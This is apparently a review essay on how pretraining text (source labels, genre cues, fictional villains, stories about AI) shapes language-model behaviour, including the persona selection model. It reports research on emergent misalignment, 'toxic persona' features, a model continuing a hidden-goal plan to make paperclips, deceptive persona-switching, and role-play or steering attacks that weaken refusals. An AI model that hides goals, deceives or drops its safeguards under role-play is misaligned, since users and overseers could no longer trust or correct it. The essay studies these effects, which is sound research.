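Researchers can also give the model the frame by placing a label in front of each training document. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text during the first 90% of training. They left the domain names out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. The loss covered only the document, so the model was not trained to predict the domain name. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 240 billion.

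Gao and colleagues also measured harmful output. They sampled 4,096 short texts from each model, with either no prompt or the Wikipedia address, and scored them with a toxicity classifier. The address lowered average toxicity in both models, and the effect was stronger in the model trained with addresses. When prompted with the address, that model was several times less toxic than the standard model without a prompt.

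So a source label can at least reduce how much toxic text a base model writes. The standard model also responded to the label, even though its training documents had no addresses in front of them. It had presumably learned what Wikipedia's address implies from links and mentions in ordinary text. The classifier was built to judge online comments, so the result mainly concerns rude language.

They did not report toxicity under an address with a bad reputation, but they did test one on common-sense questions. The model trained with addresses got 54.7% right with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. Most of the gap between the two sites therefore came from the trivia address raising the score, since the 4chan address lowered it only slightly.

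The gain in training efficiency did not depend on the names themselves. When Gao and colleagues replaced every web address with a random string, the benchmark average stayed the same. Grouping the documents was apparently enough. By the same reasoning, a model could learn what the documents under a label have in common even if the label didn't say "crime fiction". Some of these groups are quite specific. Fanfiction.net was the fifth most common domain in their corpus, with about 0.15% of all documents, which is a rough minimum for the share of fan fiction there.

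In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on educational web pages with several kinds of label. Full web addresses sped up training, but genre labels, which gave the topic and format assigned by Wettig and colleagues' classifiers, did not. Fan and colleagues also did not reproduce the earlier method's benchmark gains, though they used different data and a different evaluation suite.

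The topic and format labels were nevertheless good at steering what the model wrote. To strengthen a label's effect, Fan and colleagues compared the model's scores for each possible next token with and without the label, and scaled up the difference:

$$s = s_{\text{no label}} + \gamma\,(s_{\text{label}} - s_{\text{no label}})$$

With $\gamma = 0$ the label has no effect, with $\gamma = 1$ it has its normal effect, and larger values exaggerate it. In one example, a model completed a sentence about why Julius Caesar was assassinated, under the label for a personal blog on fashion and beauty. At $\gamma = 1$ it gave a political motive and then moved on to Roman dress codes. At $\gamma = 2$ it gave the reason as "his taste in makeup". In this case the label at normal strength shifted the text towards its frame without determining all of it, which is consistent with a graded effect.

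### When labels get in the way

Labels may also weaken a model's ability to infer the frame. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this on artificial text, where they knew the hidden source of every sequence. They generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Half the training sequences came with a label that revealed one, three or all five of those choices. At test time, the models received the start of an unlabeled sequence and had to finish it grammatically.

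| Length of prompt | No labels in training | Labels revealed 1 choice | Labels revealed 3 choices | Labels revealed all 5 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 81.0% | 80.2% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 tokens | 83.4% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 tokens | 81.6% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 tokens | 83.4% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

Given a five-token prompt, the models trained with full labels failed completely. Given 25 tokens, they did about as well as the models trained without labels, and the models trained with partial labels did slightly better. Labels helped only modestly, and only when the prompt was long enough to reveal the hidden source.

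Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the two terms of the mixture formula. A label makes $p(y \mid x, f)$ easier to learn because it identifies the grammar, but it also means the model gets less training in estimating $p(f \mid x)$. To check this, they trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with detailed labels, but most of the gap had closed by 50 to 100 tokens. All the models had about the same average next-token loss on unlabelled text, so the usual measure of pretraining would not have shown the difference.

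Fan and colleagues found something similar in real text. Their model trained with web addresses beat the standard one when the prompt contained five worked examples, but not when it contained none. If genre labels work the same way, a model trained with them might write convincing thrillers when given the thriller label but have trouble recognising a thriller from a single sentence by a user.

### Explicit labels and diffuse genre cues

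Most of what a base model learns about genre probably comes from cues in the text itself, and there is good evidence that models pick these up. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to identify a prompt's genre from Mistral-7B's internal activity. The classifiers reached F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of up to 98% on one dataset and 71% on another.

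A model's internal activity also carries much finer distinctions than genre. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, fed their models newspaper articles by 13 authors and trained classifiers on the activity at the hundredth token or earlier. Classifiers trained on the later layers identified the author every time. However, a classifier can detect information that the model never uses, so these results show that a model could tie harmful text to a genre or an author's style, but not that it does.

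In the same study, labeling pages with one of 576 combinations of topic and format did not speed up training, but free-form descriptions of topic and format did. The coarse labels plausibly add little because a few lines of text are enough to tell whether a page is, say, a news article about health, which would make $I(Y; F \mid X)$ small. If so, the label "creative writing" would also be nearly redundant on most novels. It would matter mainly for passages like the neutrally worded plan, whose genre is unclear from the text alone.

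Models can make some use of label slots even when the slots are empty. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues put the same five blank tokens in front of every document and recovered part of the benefit of real labels. The model's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the document, so it had begun to distinguish documents by quality without labels.

An explicit label differs from genre cues mainly in how firmly it fixes the frame. Castillo and colleagues built Mancelle-3B, a model that receives descriptions of the upcoming text through a separate channel, which the text itself cannot alter. They steered it towards harmless concepts such as loans and mortgages, then let an attacker add text to the prompt to undo the steering. The model kept 92% of its score for expressing the concept, while Qwen2.5-3B, steered by an ordinary instruction in the prompt, kept 26%.

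The separate channel does not explain all of that difference. Castillo and colleagues also fine-tuned a model of similar size to follow such instructions, and it kept 85% of its score. When the attacker could instead optimise the numerical form of the added tokens, that model lost more than half of its score, while Mancelle-3B kept at least 81%. A frame that a model infers from the text is easier to change than one given through a separate channel, because anyone who can add text can add cues to a different frame.

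Castillo and colleagues also deliberately made the label more useful for prediction by splicing together segments from different documents, which made the earlier text a worse guide to what came next. Splicing made the labelled model about 12% easier to steer at full strength, as expected from the mutual-information argument, but this result comes from comparing a few earlier training runs of smaller models.

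Developers have begun to train large production models with explicit labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting a line of metadata before each training example that gives its content type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. "Book" covers both thrillers and accounting textbooks, so a model trained this way would still need the domain, the source or the text itself to tell them apart. Labelling passages as harmful is a separate technique with its own effects.

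### From documents to conversations

The derivation describes how a model continues documents like those in its training data, and a conversation with an assistant is an unusual document. Suppose a user writes that she needs a way for her bookkeeper to get money out of a hospital, and asks what the bookkeeper should do. The request could come from a forum for novelists, an auditing exam or a chat between two people planning a fraud. The formula weights each frame by its probability given the request, but it does not supply those probabilities, and neither would counts of web pages by genre.

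It also leaves open who is responsible for the harm in a continuation. In a conversation, the same harmful words could be the bookkeeper's dialogue or the assistant's own advice to the user, and the model has to infer which it is writing. Post-training can change both the frame the model infers and what it writes within that frame. Gao and colleagues did not study how their labels interact with post-training, so their results don't show which of those sources an assistant will resemble when a user asks it for help, even if all the model's training documents carried an address.

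## Characters in text and the assistant's character

Knowing what sort of person the hospital bookkeeper is, as well as what sort of book she is in, helps predict what she does next. Like the genre, her character is a hidden variable that a model can infer from the text. Several writers have extended this idea to assistants, arguing that a language model simulates many characters, including the assistant that answers users. On this view, what a model learns from fictional villains would affect users only if the assistant came to resemble a villain.

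### Language models as simulators of characters

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next token sometimes infers a rough, partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author or of people mentioned in it, and that this representation then influences what the model writes next.

Andreas illustrated both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed a different set, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no information about who had written which article.

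Of the articles the trained network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the rest only with an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify an article's author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network could imitate an author with consistent beliefs, even though the network as a whole had none.

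Real authors do more than list facts, and Andreas stresses that real models infer authors' intentions imperfectly. But he cites a similar result from real text. Researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, and a single unit came to track whether a reviewer was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

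The pseudonymous writer janus supplied much of the vocabulary for this account in *Simulators* (2022). The essay calls the trained network a *simulator* and the characters in its output *simulacra*. It compares the network to the laws of physics, which have no goals themselves but govern animals that do. It also proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any aims.

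A model that simulates a villain therefore doesn't have to share the villain's aims. According to the essay, an ambitious villain's downfall through hubris is a predictable narrative pattern, so a good predictor will write the downfall too. In the thriller, the model has to predict the auditor as well as the bookkeeper, and also the author, who may want the fraud to fail.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who has not settled on a part. If a chatbot plays twenty questions and a user asks it several times to reveal the object it was "thinking of", it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. Similarly, a range of characters remains possible during a conversation, and each turn rules some out.

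The developer's description of the assistant is only the start of this process. A long conversation can extend or overwrite that description, so a user can lead the model into playing a very different character, sometimes without meaning to. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot has no true voice underneath and that it is "role-play all the way down". They don't find this especially reassuring, because a model that role-plays fraud using a real bank account still costs someone money.

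Their argument is about base models. They say it is unclear how reinforcement learning affects the metaphor, and that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. That leaves open whether the account applies to the assistants people use.

### The persona selection model

The *persona selection model* of Marks and colleagues starts from the premise that pretraining teaches a network to simulate a wide range of *personas*, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant persona. Marks and colleagues argue that this persona's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

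Each post-training example serves as evidence about the assistant. Suppose an example pairs a request $x$ with a reply $y$. The persona selection model asks what sort of character would give that reply, and predicts that training will make the assistant more like that character. If $c$ stands for a possible character, an idealised version of this update is Bayes' rule:

$$p(c \mid x, y) \propto p(c)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

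Here $p(c)$ is the probability that the assistant is character $c$ before training on the example, and $p(y \mid x, c)$ is the probability that this character would give the reply. Marks and colleagues think a strict version of this rule, in which training only updates these probabilities, is probably too strong.

For example, suppose a user asks how to organise supplier payments, and the reply in the training data recommends letting one employee both enter suppliers and approve their bills. Suppose also that before training on this reply, the assistant is honest and competent with probability 97%, careless with probability 2% and malicious with probability 1%. If these characters would give this bad advice 1%, 30% and 60% of the time respectively, the updated probabilities are about 45%, 28% and 28%. These numbers are invented, and real training makes many small adjustments instead of one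 large one. But the example shows how training on a single kind of bad reply could make an assistant worse in general, since a malicious character also behaves badly in other ways.

If the user had instead asked for an example of a badly designed payment system to use in a training course, all three characters would have given much the same reply, so the reply would have been almost no evidence of which one the assistant is. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play. Praise for the performance teaches the child to act, and doesn't encourage bullying the way praise for real bullying would.

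Some behaviour of finished assistants fits this account well. A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and would deliver the goods in person. Post-training seems unlikely to reward this, but a human shopkeeper might naturally say it. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock aim of dangerous AIs in discussions of AI takeover.

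However, it is easy to make the persona selection model fit results after the fact. In the payments example, suppose 10% of advisers are careless and 1% are malicious. After the same bad reply, the probability that the assistant is careless is 67%, and the probability that it is malicious is only 13%. A supporter could therefore explain either a mostly careless model or a markedly malicious one by choosing suitable base rates, which nobody has measured. Predictions made before an experiment would be much better evidence.

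### What the account predicts about fictional villains

A villain's lines in a novel teach the model how that sort of person behaves, but they don't directly suggest that the assistant is a villain. The mixture formula from the discussion of genre makes this more precise if we replace frames with characters $c$. More text with villains mainly changes $p(y \mid x, c)$, which describes how a villain behaves. The weight $p(c \mid x)$ of a villain in the conversation is what matters to a user asking an ordinary question. In the following table, again with invented numbers, an honest assistant gives harmful advice 0.1% of the time. A villain gives it 60% of the time, or 80% after the model has trained on more thrillers.

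| Situation | Weight of the villain | Harmful advice, original training | Harmful advice, more thrillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.18% |
| Ordinary request, after post-training on some suspicious replies | 5% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Conversation that makes the assistant look like a villain | 50% | 30% | 40% |

The extra thrillers hardly affect ordinary requests, but they raise misbehaviour by ten percentage points in a conversation that evokes a villain. This is the pattern of a frame-gated disposition. On these numbers, misbehaviour in ordinary use becomes substantial only if the villain's weight changes, and post-training can change that weight without any fiction.

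The assistant's dishonesty would depend on the character and not necessarily on the genre. A thriller scene with an honest auditor shouldn't make the assistant dishonest, but an ordinary conversation might if the assistant's earlier replies sound like the bookkeeper's. The character's traits should also appear together. A model that has taken on the bookkeeper's character to discuss invoices might lie about something else, even if the conversation hasn't mentioned it. There would be no reason to expect this if the model had only learned that thrillers contain certain sentences about invoices.

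The more closely a character resembles the assistant, the more it should matter. This is another reason to worry more about the how-to page than about the thriller, and to worry about stories in which the wrongdoer is an AI.

Marks and colleagues also suggest that the model might simulate a whole story with the assistant in it. In such a story, a helpful character might slowly become corrupt, like the chemistry teacher in the television series *Breaking Bad*. The assistant would then have no bad traits at the start, so a test of its character early in the conversation would find none. Marks and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, but it implies that the plots of fiction in pretraining text could matter as well as the villains.

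### Evidence from inside models

If assistants draw on characters from pretraining, the same internal patterns should be active when a model processes text about a villain and when it behaves like one. Researchers look for such patterns with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many *features*, only a few of which are active at once. They can then *steer* the model by adding or subtracting a feature while it generates text, to test whether the feature affects behaviour.

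Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this method on GPT-4o to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as wrong advice about cars, makes a model misbehave broadly. Their autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from the model's activity on pretraining text. They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active in the misaligned models and used steering to test which of them controlled the misbehaviour.

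The most powerful feature was one they named "toxic persona". In ordinary documents, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The feature also increased recommendations of illegal acts without increasing factual errors. This pattern looks more like a character with a set of traits than like general damage to the model.

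Four of the ten features with the most control over misalignment also relate to fiction. Wang and colleagues describe them as sarcasm in fiction, conflict in fiction, understatement in fictional narratives, and miscellaneous fiction or narration. Several others concern sarcasm or satire. So GPT-4o uses some of the same internal features for storytelling and for misaligned behavior as an assistant.

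This is good evidence of a link between how the model represents fictional characters and how the assistant behaves, but it doesn't show that fiction created the link. The researchers named the features from examples in an open web dataset and a chat dataset, not from the text GPT-4o trained on. A feature that activates on a fictional villain may have formed largely from real people's abuse on forums. It may also stay inactive in ordinary use until something like fine-tuning on bad advice increases its activation.

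Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace such features back to documents. In all four open models they studied, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, fine-tuning on harmful advice strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play, and weakened features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with one feature of Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

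The researchers then ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated 23 of these harmful features. Most of the top pages came from blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects. The top pages also included many descriptions of villains from fan sites, text about domination and coercion, and some first-person accounts by victims of abuse. The features evidently respond to subject or tone as well as to wickedness, in both fiction and non-fiction.

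Vetter and colleagues next tested whether this text could make an assistant misbehave. For three of the features, they selected the best-matching human-written pages, removed web clutter, and put a fitting user request before each page so that the page became the assistant's reply. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write new requests and replies based on the same pages. They fine-tuned models on each set and counted misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

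| Fine-tuning data | Highest rate of misaligned answers | Incoherent answers in that run |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages as replies | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Model-written replies based on those pages | 10.8% | 5.0% |

The human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. The model-written replies made them misaligned but still coherent, even when the pages came from a different model's feature. Replies based on random pages had a weaker effect, so both the content of the villainous pages and the style of the replies mattered.

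Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that model-written replies may be an efficient way to specify which one. This would fit the prediction that a model associates a villain's lines only with the villain until something links them to the assistant. But the human-written pages may have failed simply because a blog post is an odd reply to a question. A short fine-tuning run on 1,000 pages is also a poor substitute for pretraining on billions. The researchers say their attribution is correlational, and they did not have the pretraining text of any of the four models.

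Marks and colleagues describe similar evidence from research on *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. Adding a vector to that activity brings out its trait. Fine-tuning data, a developer's instructions and examples in the prompt can all move a model along the same vector. The vector for evil breaks down into more specific features, such as insults and psychological manipulation, which are active on pretraining text that illustrates them. A frame in the prompt could therefore shift the model's character as bad fine-tuning does, though the shift would be temporary rather than permanent.

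*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction associated with the assistant persona as a whole. According to Marks and colleagues' summary, the assistant is at one extreme of this axis, near helpful human professionals, and steering a model the other way can make it stop identifying as an AI. The same axis exists in the base models, where it seems to represent assistant-like people. Post-training therefore appears to have used a character type that pretraining had already produced.

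The model's position on the axis is not very stable. *The Assistant Axis* reports that deliberate prompting can move it away from the assistant's end, and that some natural conversations do so by accident. Marks and colleagues give emotional conversations as an example. A user could therefore weaken the assistant persona without asking for a story or a role, which would make it hard for a developer to list the frames that have this effect.

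All these studies measured models after pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining text itself, training billion-parameter models on mixtures of ordinary web text and 4chan posts. As the share of 4chan text rose, the models' internal representation of toxicity became less entangled with other concepts. The base models wrote more toxic text, but steering could remove the toxicity with less damage to their general abilities.

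That result suggests that exposure to bad text can increase a behaviour and also make it easier to isolate. A model that has read many abusive posts may represent abusiveness more distinctly, and post-training could then steer the model away from it more cleanly. However, the experiment varied the amount of toxic text but not its framing, and models may not represent politely worded harm as distinctly.

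Research on internal features may also overstate the evidence for the persona account. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those learned during post-training, so researchers may notice them more often. Features specific to post-trained models made up less than 1% of the total in one study, and they often concern refusals or other behaviour particular to assistants. Refusal may therefore be partly a new skill learned in post-training, and not just a trait of a character learned in pretraining.

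### Rival accounts of the assistant

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. On one extreme view, the network has its own aims and plays the assistant only when that serves them. People often picture such a network as a *shoggoth*, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. If this view is right, knowing the assistant's character would not be enough to predict what the system does. The system would misbehave when it had an opportunity to achieve its hidden aims, and there would be no particular reason for its misbehaviour to depend on the genre of the conversation.

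How models behave outside conversations is evidence against a strong version of this view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. It behaved much like a base model and showed no sign of goals that persisted when the assistant was absent.

In another experiment, they wrote texts in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the assistant gets a task it likes or one it dislikes, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict the result. In one case, the model gave a probability of 88% to the outcome leading to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The base model typically gave each about 50%. The assistant's preferences had thus affected the model's prediction of the user's words, even though post-training had not directly targeted such predictions.

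Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject when the researchers gave it an unfinished document on making a biological weapon, again outside any conversation. These results could come from an independent agent behind the assistant or from the assistant's traits leaking into everything the model writes. Either way, a disposition that post-training taught in one context appeared in others. Villainous traits might leak in the same way if post-training reinforced them, but the results give less reason to expect leaks from novels, where the traits belong to one character among many.

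A more modest alternative is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. If a developer trained the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics came up. The system would be deceptive even though neither character was lying. If post-training rewarded different characters in different contexts, such a mechanism could also produce gating that doesn't come from novels.

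Heavy reinforcement learning might change the assistant more deeply. Suppose pretraining builds a circuit that can simulate any author, and early post-training fixes its setting at "helpful and honest assistant". Long training on difficult tasks could distort that setting. If small deceptions help complete tasks, training might preserve the word "honest" but gradually change what counts as honesty. The assistant would still derive from a character in human text, but it might no longer resemble any character people have written about.

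On that view, the influence of fiction should fade as reinforcement learning grows. Networks can learn goal-directed behaviour without human text, as programs that taught themselves chess and Go did. Marks and colleagues expect that larger-scale post-training could weaken their account, but they had not found it less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training. This is an informal impression from people who work with the models, and covers only one year.

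Finally, some people regard assistants as shallow pattern-matchers with no stable character. Claude Haiku 4.5's habit of rejecting correct sums is some evidence for this view. In one case it rejected a sum just after confirming it in its reasoning, which no ordinary person in a novel or on a forum would do. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is probably trying to portray the assistant but has contradictory beliefs about it, much as an actor given inconsistent stage directions may fail to play a realistic character.

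That reply is reasonable, but it makes the persona account harder to test, because almost any strange behaviour could count as a failed portrayal. Evidence that traits occur together is more useful. Pattern-matching does not easily explain why bad advice about cars should lead a model to recommend other crimes, or why one internal feature should control both. It better explains narrow habits, such as answering "no" to easy sums. Both mechanisms could operate in the same model, which might link a frame to harmful text through a narrow habit in some cases and through a whole character in others.

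### What role-play compliance reveals about pretraining

Requests for role-play or stories can weaken an assistant's refusals. This has several possible causes, one of which is that the model learned from novels and role-play to misbehave in those contexts.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the more careful measurements. The researchers assigned eight fictional characters to seven models from four families. The characters ranged from Michael Scott, the hapless manager in a television comedy, to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. At ten points in conversations of over 100 rounds, the researchers tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound harmful.

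At the start of a conversation, models assigned a character answered more of the harmful requests than the same models without one. They also refused more of the harmless requests, and these refusals became more common as conversations about the character went on. After 102 rounds of one such conversation, a model playing the teenager Juno MacGuff refused to give Minnie Mouse's address, replying that she was not some Disney character's personal assistant. This refusal came from the character's personality and had little to do with safety.

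As the conversations continued, the models gradually lost their assigned characters, and their refusal rate for harmful requests rose toward its usual level. They kept to a character better when the conversation was about that character than when the user wanted help with practical tasks. So a role's effect on refusals is partly temporary, at least when the role comes from an instruction at the start. *The Assistant Axis* instead describes drift away from the assistant, and the kind of conversation probably affects the drift in both cases.

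The changes in refusal fit the persona account but don't establish it. Models with an assigned character were also worse at following ordinary instructions, so they may have just been worse at judging requests. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report their main results as averages over all eight characters, a mix of villains and comic figures. They also did not vary the pretraining text, so they could not tell where the behaviour came from.

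A story or role could weaken a model's refusals for at least three reasons. The model may have learned from pretraining text that harmful content belongs in fiction and role-play. Safety training may have covered plain requests thoroughly but stories poorly, which would make refusals weaker in stories even if the pretraining text presented harm the same way in every frame. Or the model may just be following instructions, since a user who asks for a convincing villain has asked for villainous lines, and writing them is often legitimate.

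The explanations make different predictions in other tests:

| Test | Tie learned in pretraining | Gap in safety training | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change how often stories endorse harm in pretraining, and keep post-training the same | Behaviour in stories changes | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Give a base model the same neutral passage in a thriller and in a report | More harmful continuations in the frame where harm was common | No prediction, since safety training has not begun | No prediction, since nobody has asked for harm |
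| Use a frame that was new to safety training but rarely contained harm in pretraining | Refusals mostly hold | Refusals weaken | Refusals weaken only if the instructions call for harm |
| Set an ordinary task in a thriller, with no dishonest role and no request for harm | Some unrequested harm | Little or no harm | No harm |

Changing the pretraining text is the most informative of these tests because it alters only the supposed cause. It is also the most expensive, although a researcher could start with small models. Li and colleagues came fairly close by varying the amount of 4chan text, but testing the frame would require training one model on harmful material in fiction and another on the same material in non-fiction.

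A test that uses a thriller but gives the assistant no dishonest role would be easier to run. A researcher could give an assistant control of a simulated hospital ledger, describe the setting in the style of a crime novel, and ask it to pay only the genuine invoices. If the assistant paid a false one, the user's instructions could not explain it. The researcher would also need to run the same task written as a plain office memo, to check that the assistant hadn't just made a mistake.

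Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o whose post-training had omitted refusals. It scored 7% on their measure of misalignment because of faults in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, but it was not malicious in general. This is indirect evidence that safety training does not hide an underlying malicious character. Similarly, an assistant that answers a harmful request inside a story may have lost only its tendency to refuse, so its compliance is weak evidence that it is disposed to do harm.

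The explanations can also be true together. Pretraining might link harm with fiction, and safety training might remove that link except in the kinds of story that developers forgot to include. Adding more refusals in stories to the safety training would then make the behaviour disappear whether or not pretraining had caused it, so the improvement would be weak evidence about the cause, even if the extra training were a good fix.

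## Stories about AI and the behaviour of AI assistants

Researchers have tested the effects of stories about AI more thoroughly than those of other depictions of villainy. They have removed text about AI from pretraining data, added text in which AIs behave well or badly, and measured how the resulting models behave. Under the persona selection model, such stories should also influence the assistant more than thrillers about human criminals do, because prompts often identify the assistant as an AI.

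*Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the hypothesis that models misbehave partly because their training text describes AIs as misbehaving. TurnTrout set it out in a March 2025 essay and called for a way to measure the effect in existing models, then small trials of possible remedies, then a large trial by a developer. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with the essay but worried that people would use it to blame those who warn about AI. TurnTrout then added a note advising readers to intervene on AI training, not on human conversations. Another commenter, Raemon, thought the effect could matter for early systems but expected a much more capable one to work out for itself that deception is useful.

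### Pretraining with different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The models differed only in what their training text contained about AI.

For one model, the team used a list of keywords to remove documents about AI from the pretraining data. They removed any document that mentioned HAL 9000 or large language models, or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". They replaced the removed documents, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining documents, with other web text.

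For other models, the team added synthetic documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice and takes either the aligned or the misaligned action. These documents made up about 1% of the training text and were written as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. The experiment therefore mixed fictional and non-fictional frames without comparing them.

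The researchers wrote 4,174 questions to measure misalignment, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered only the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. The researchers based the other 1,503 on a textbook to test whether any effect extended to situations the documents had not covered.

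The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. "Final stage" means an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining, half of them synthetic.

| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained and told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
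| Unfiltered, misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Unfiltered, misaligned documents in midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Unfiltered, misaligned documents in final stage | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 42.6 |
| Unfiltered, aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Unfiltered, aligned documents in midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Unfiltered, aligned documents in final stage | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
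| Filtered, aligned documents throughout | 4.2 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 7.3 |
| Filtered, aligned documents in midtraining | 2.3 | 0.8 | 20.4 | 12.6 |
| Filtered, aligned documents in final stage | 2.8 | 1.5 | 11.9 | 12.4 |

Aligned documents had the clearest effect. Adding them throughout training cut the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions. Adding misaligned documents throughout training raised the first rate only to 51% and made no difference on the textbook questions.

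A model that picked at random would score 50%, which makes the unfiltered model's 45% difficult to interpret. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position. Since Tice and colleagues averaged over both answer orders, this bias pulls its score towards 50%. The score may therefore reflect difficulty with the questions more than a tendency to misbehave learned from ordinary web text. Such difficulty cannot explain the scores of 67% and 74% when misaligned documents came late in training.

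Filtering lowered the rate to 31%, which is some evidence that ordinary AI text has an influence. But the filter also removed a lot of news, software documentation and military writing, so the result doesn't show that removing science fiction caused the drop.

### What survived further training

Every model then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The model with aligned documents throughout still did much better than the unfiltered one, at 13% against 35%, though its rate had risen slightly from 9%. Tice and colleagues attribute the increase to safety examples that dealt mostly with misuse by people and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking by AIs.

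Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout made misaligned choices only 27% of the time after post-training, less often than the model with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, as in the earlier experiment where 4chan posts made toxicity easier to remove. However, models trained on such documents only late in training still made misaligned choices about 45% of the time after post-training, more often than the unfiltered model.

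The team next fine-tuned the finished models on 1.86 million harmless conversations, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, to see whether older tendencies would resurface. They mostly did not, and the rates stayed near their post-training levels. In an early version of the study, however, a shorter run of harmless fine-tuning returned the models trained on ordinary or misaligned text to roughly the rates of their base models. Because the two versions reached opposite results, the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

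Training on aligned documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all four main models misbehaved broadly. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model trained on aligned documents now recommended absolute censorship.

The documents also had little effect on general personality. Tice and colleagues gave the models a questionnaire of about 8,000 items, again telling them that they were AIs. Aligned documents lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but broad traits such as openness and agreeableness hardly differed between models. Post-training then removed most of the differences in the darker traits. If the documents had given the assistant a whole new character, the change should have been broader and more lasting.

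### Content or timing

Tice and colleagues present their results as a reason to work on alignment before post-training starts. A model that enters post-training expecting AIs to behave well might be less likely to pick up bad goals there. On this view, the documents work partly because the model sees them early. A sceptic could answer that the documents worked because they gave the model practice for the test, in which case they should work about as well at any stage.

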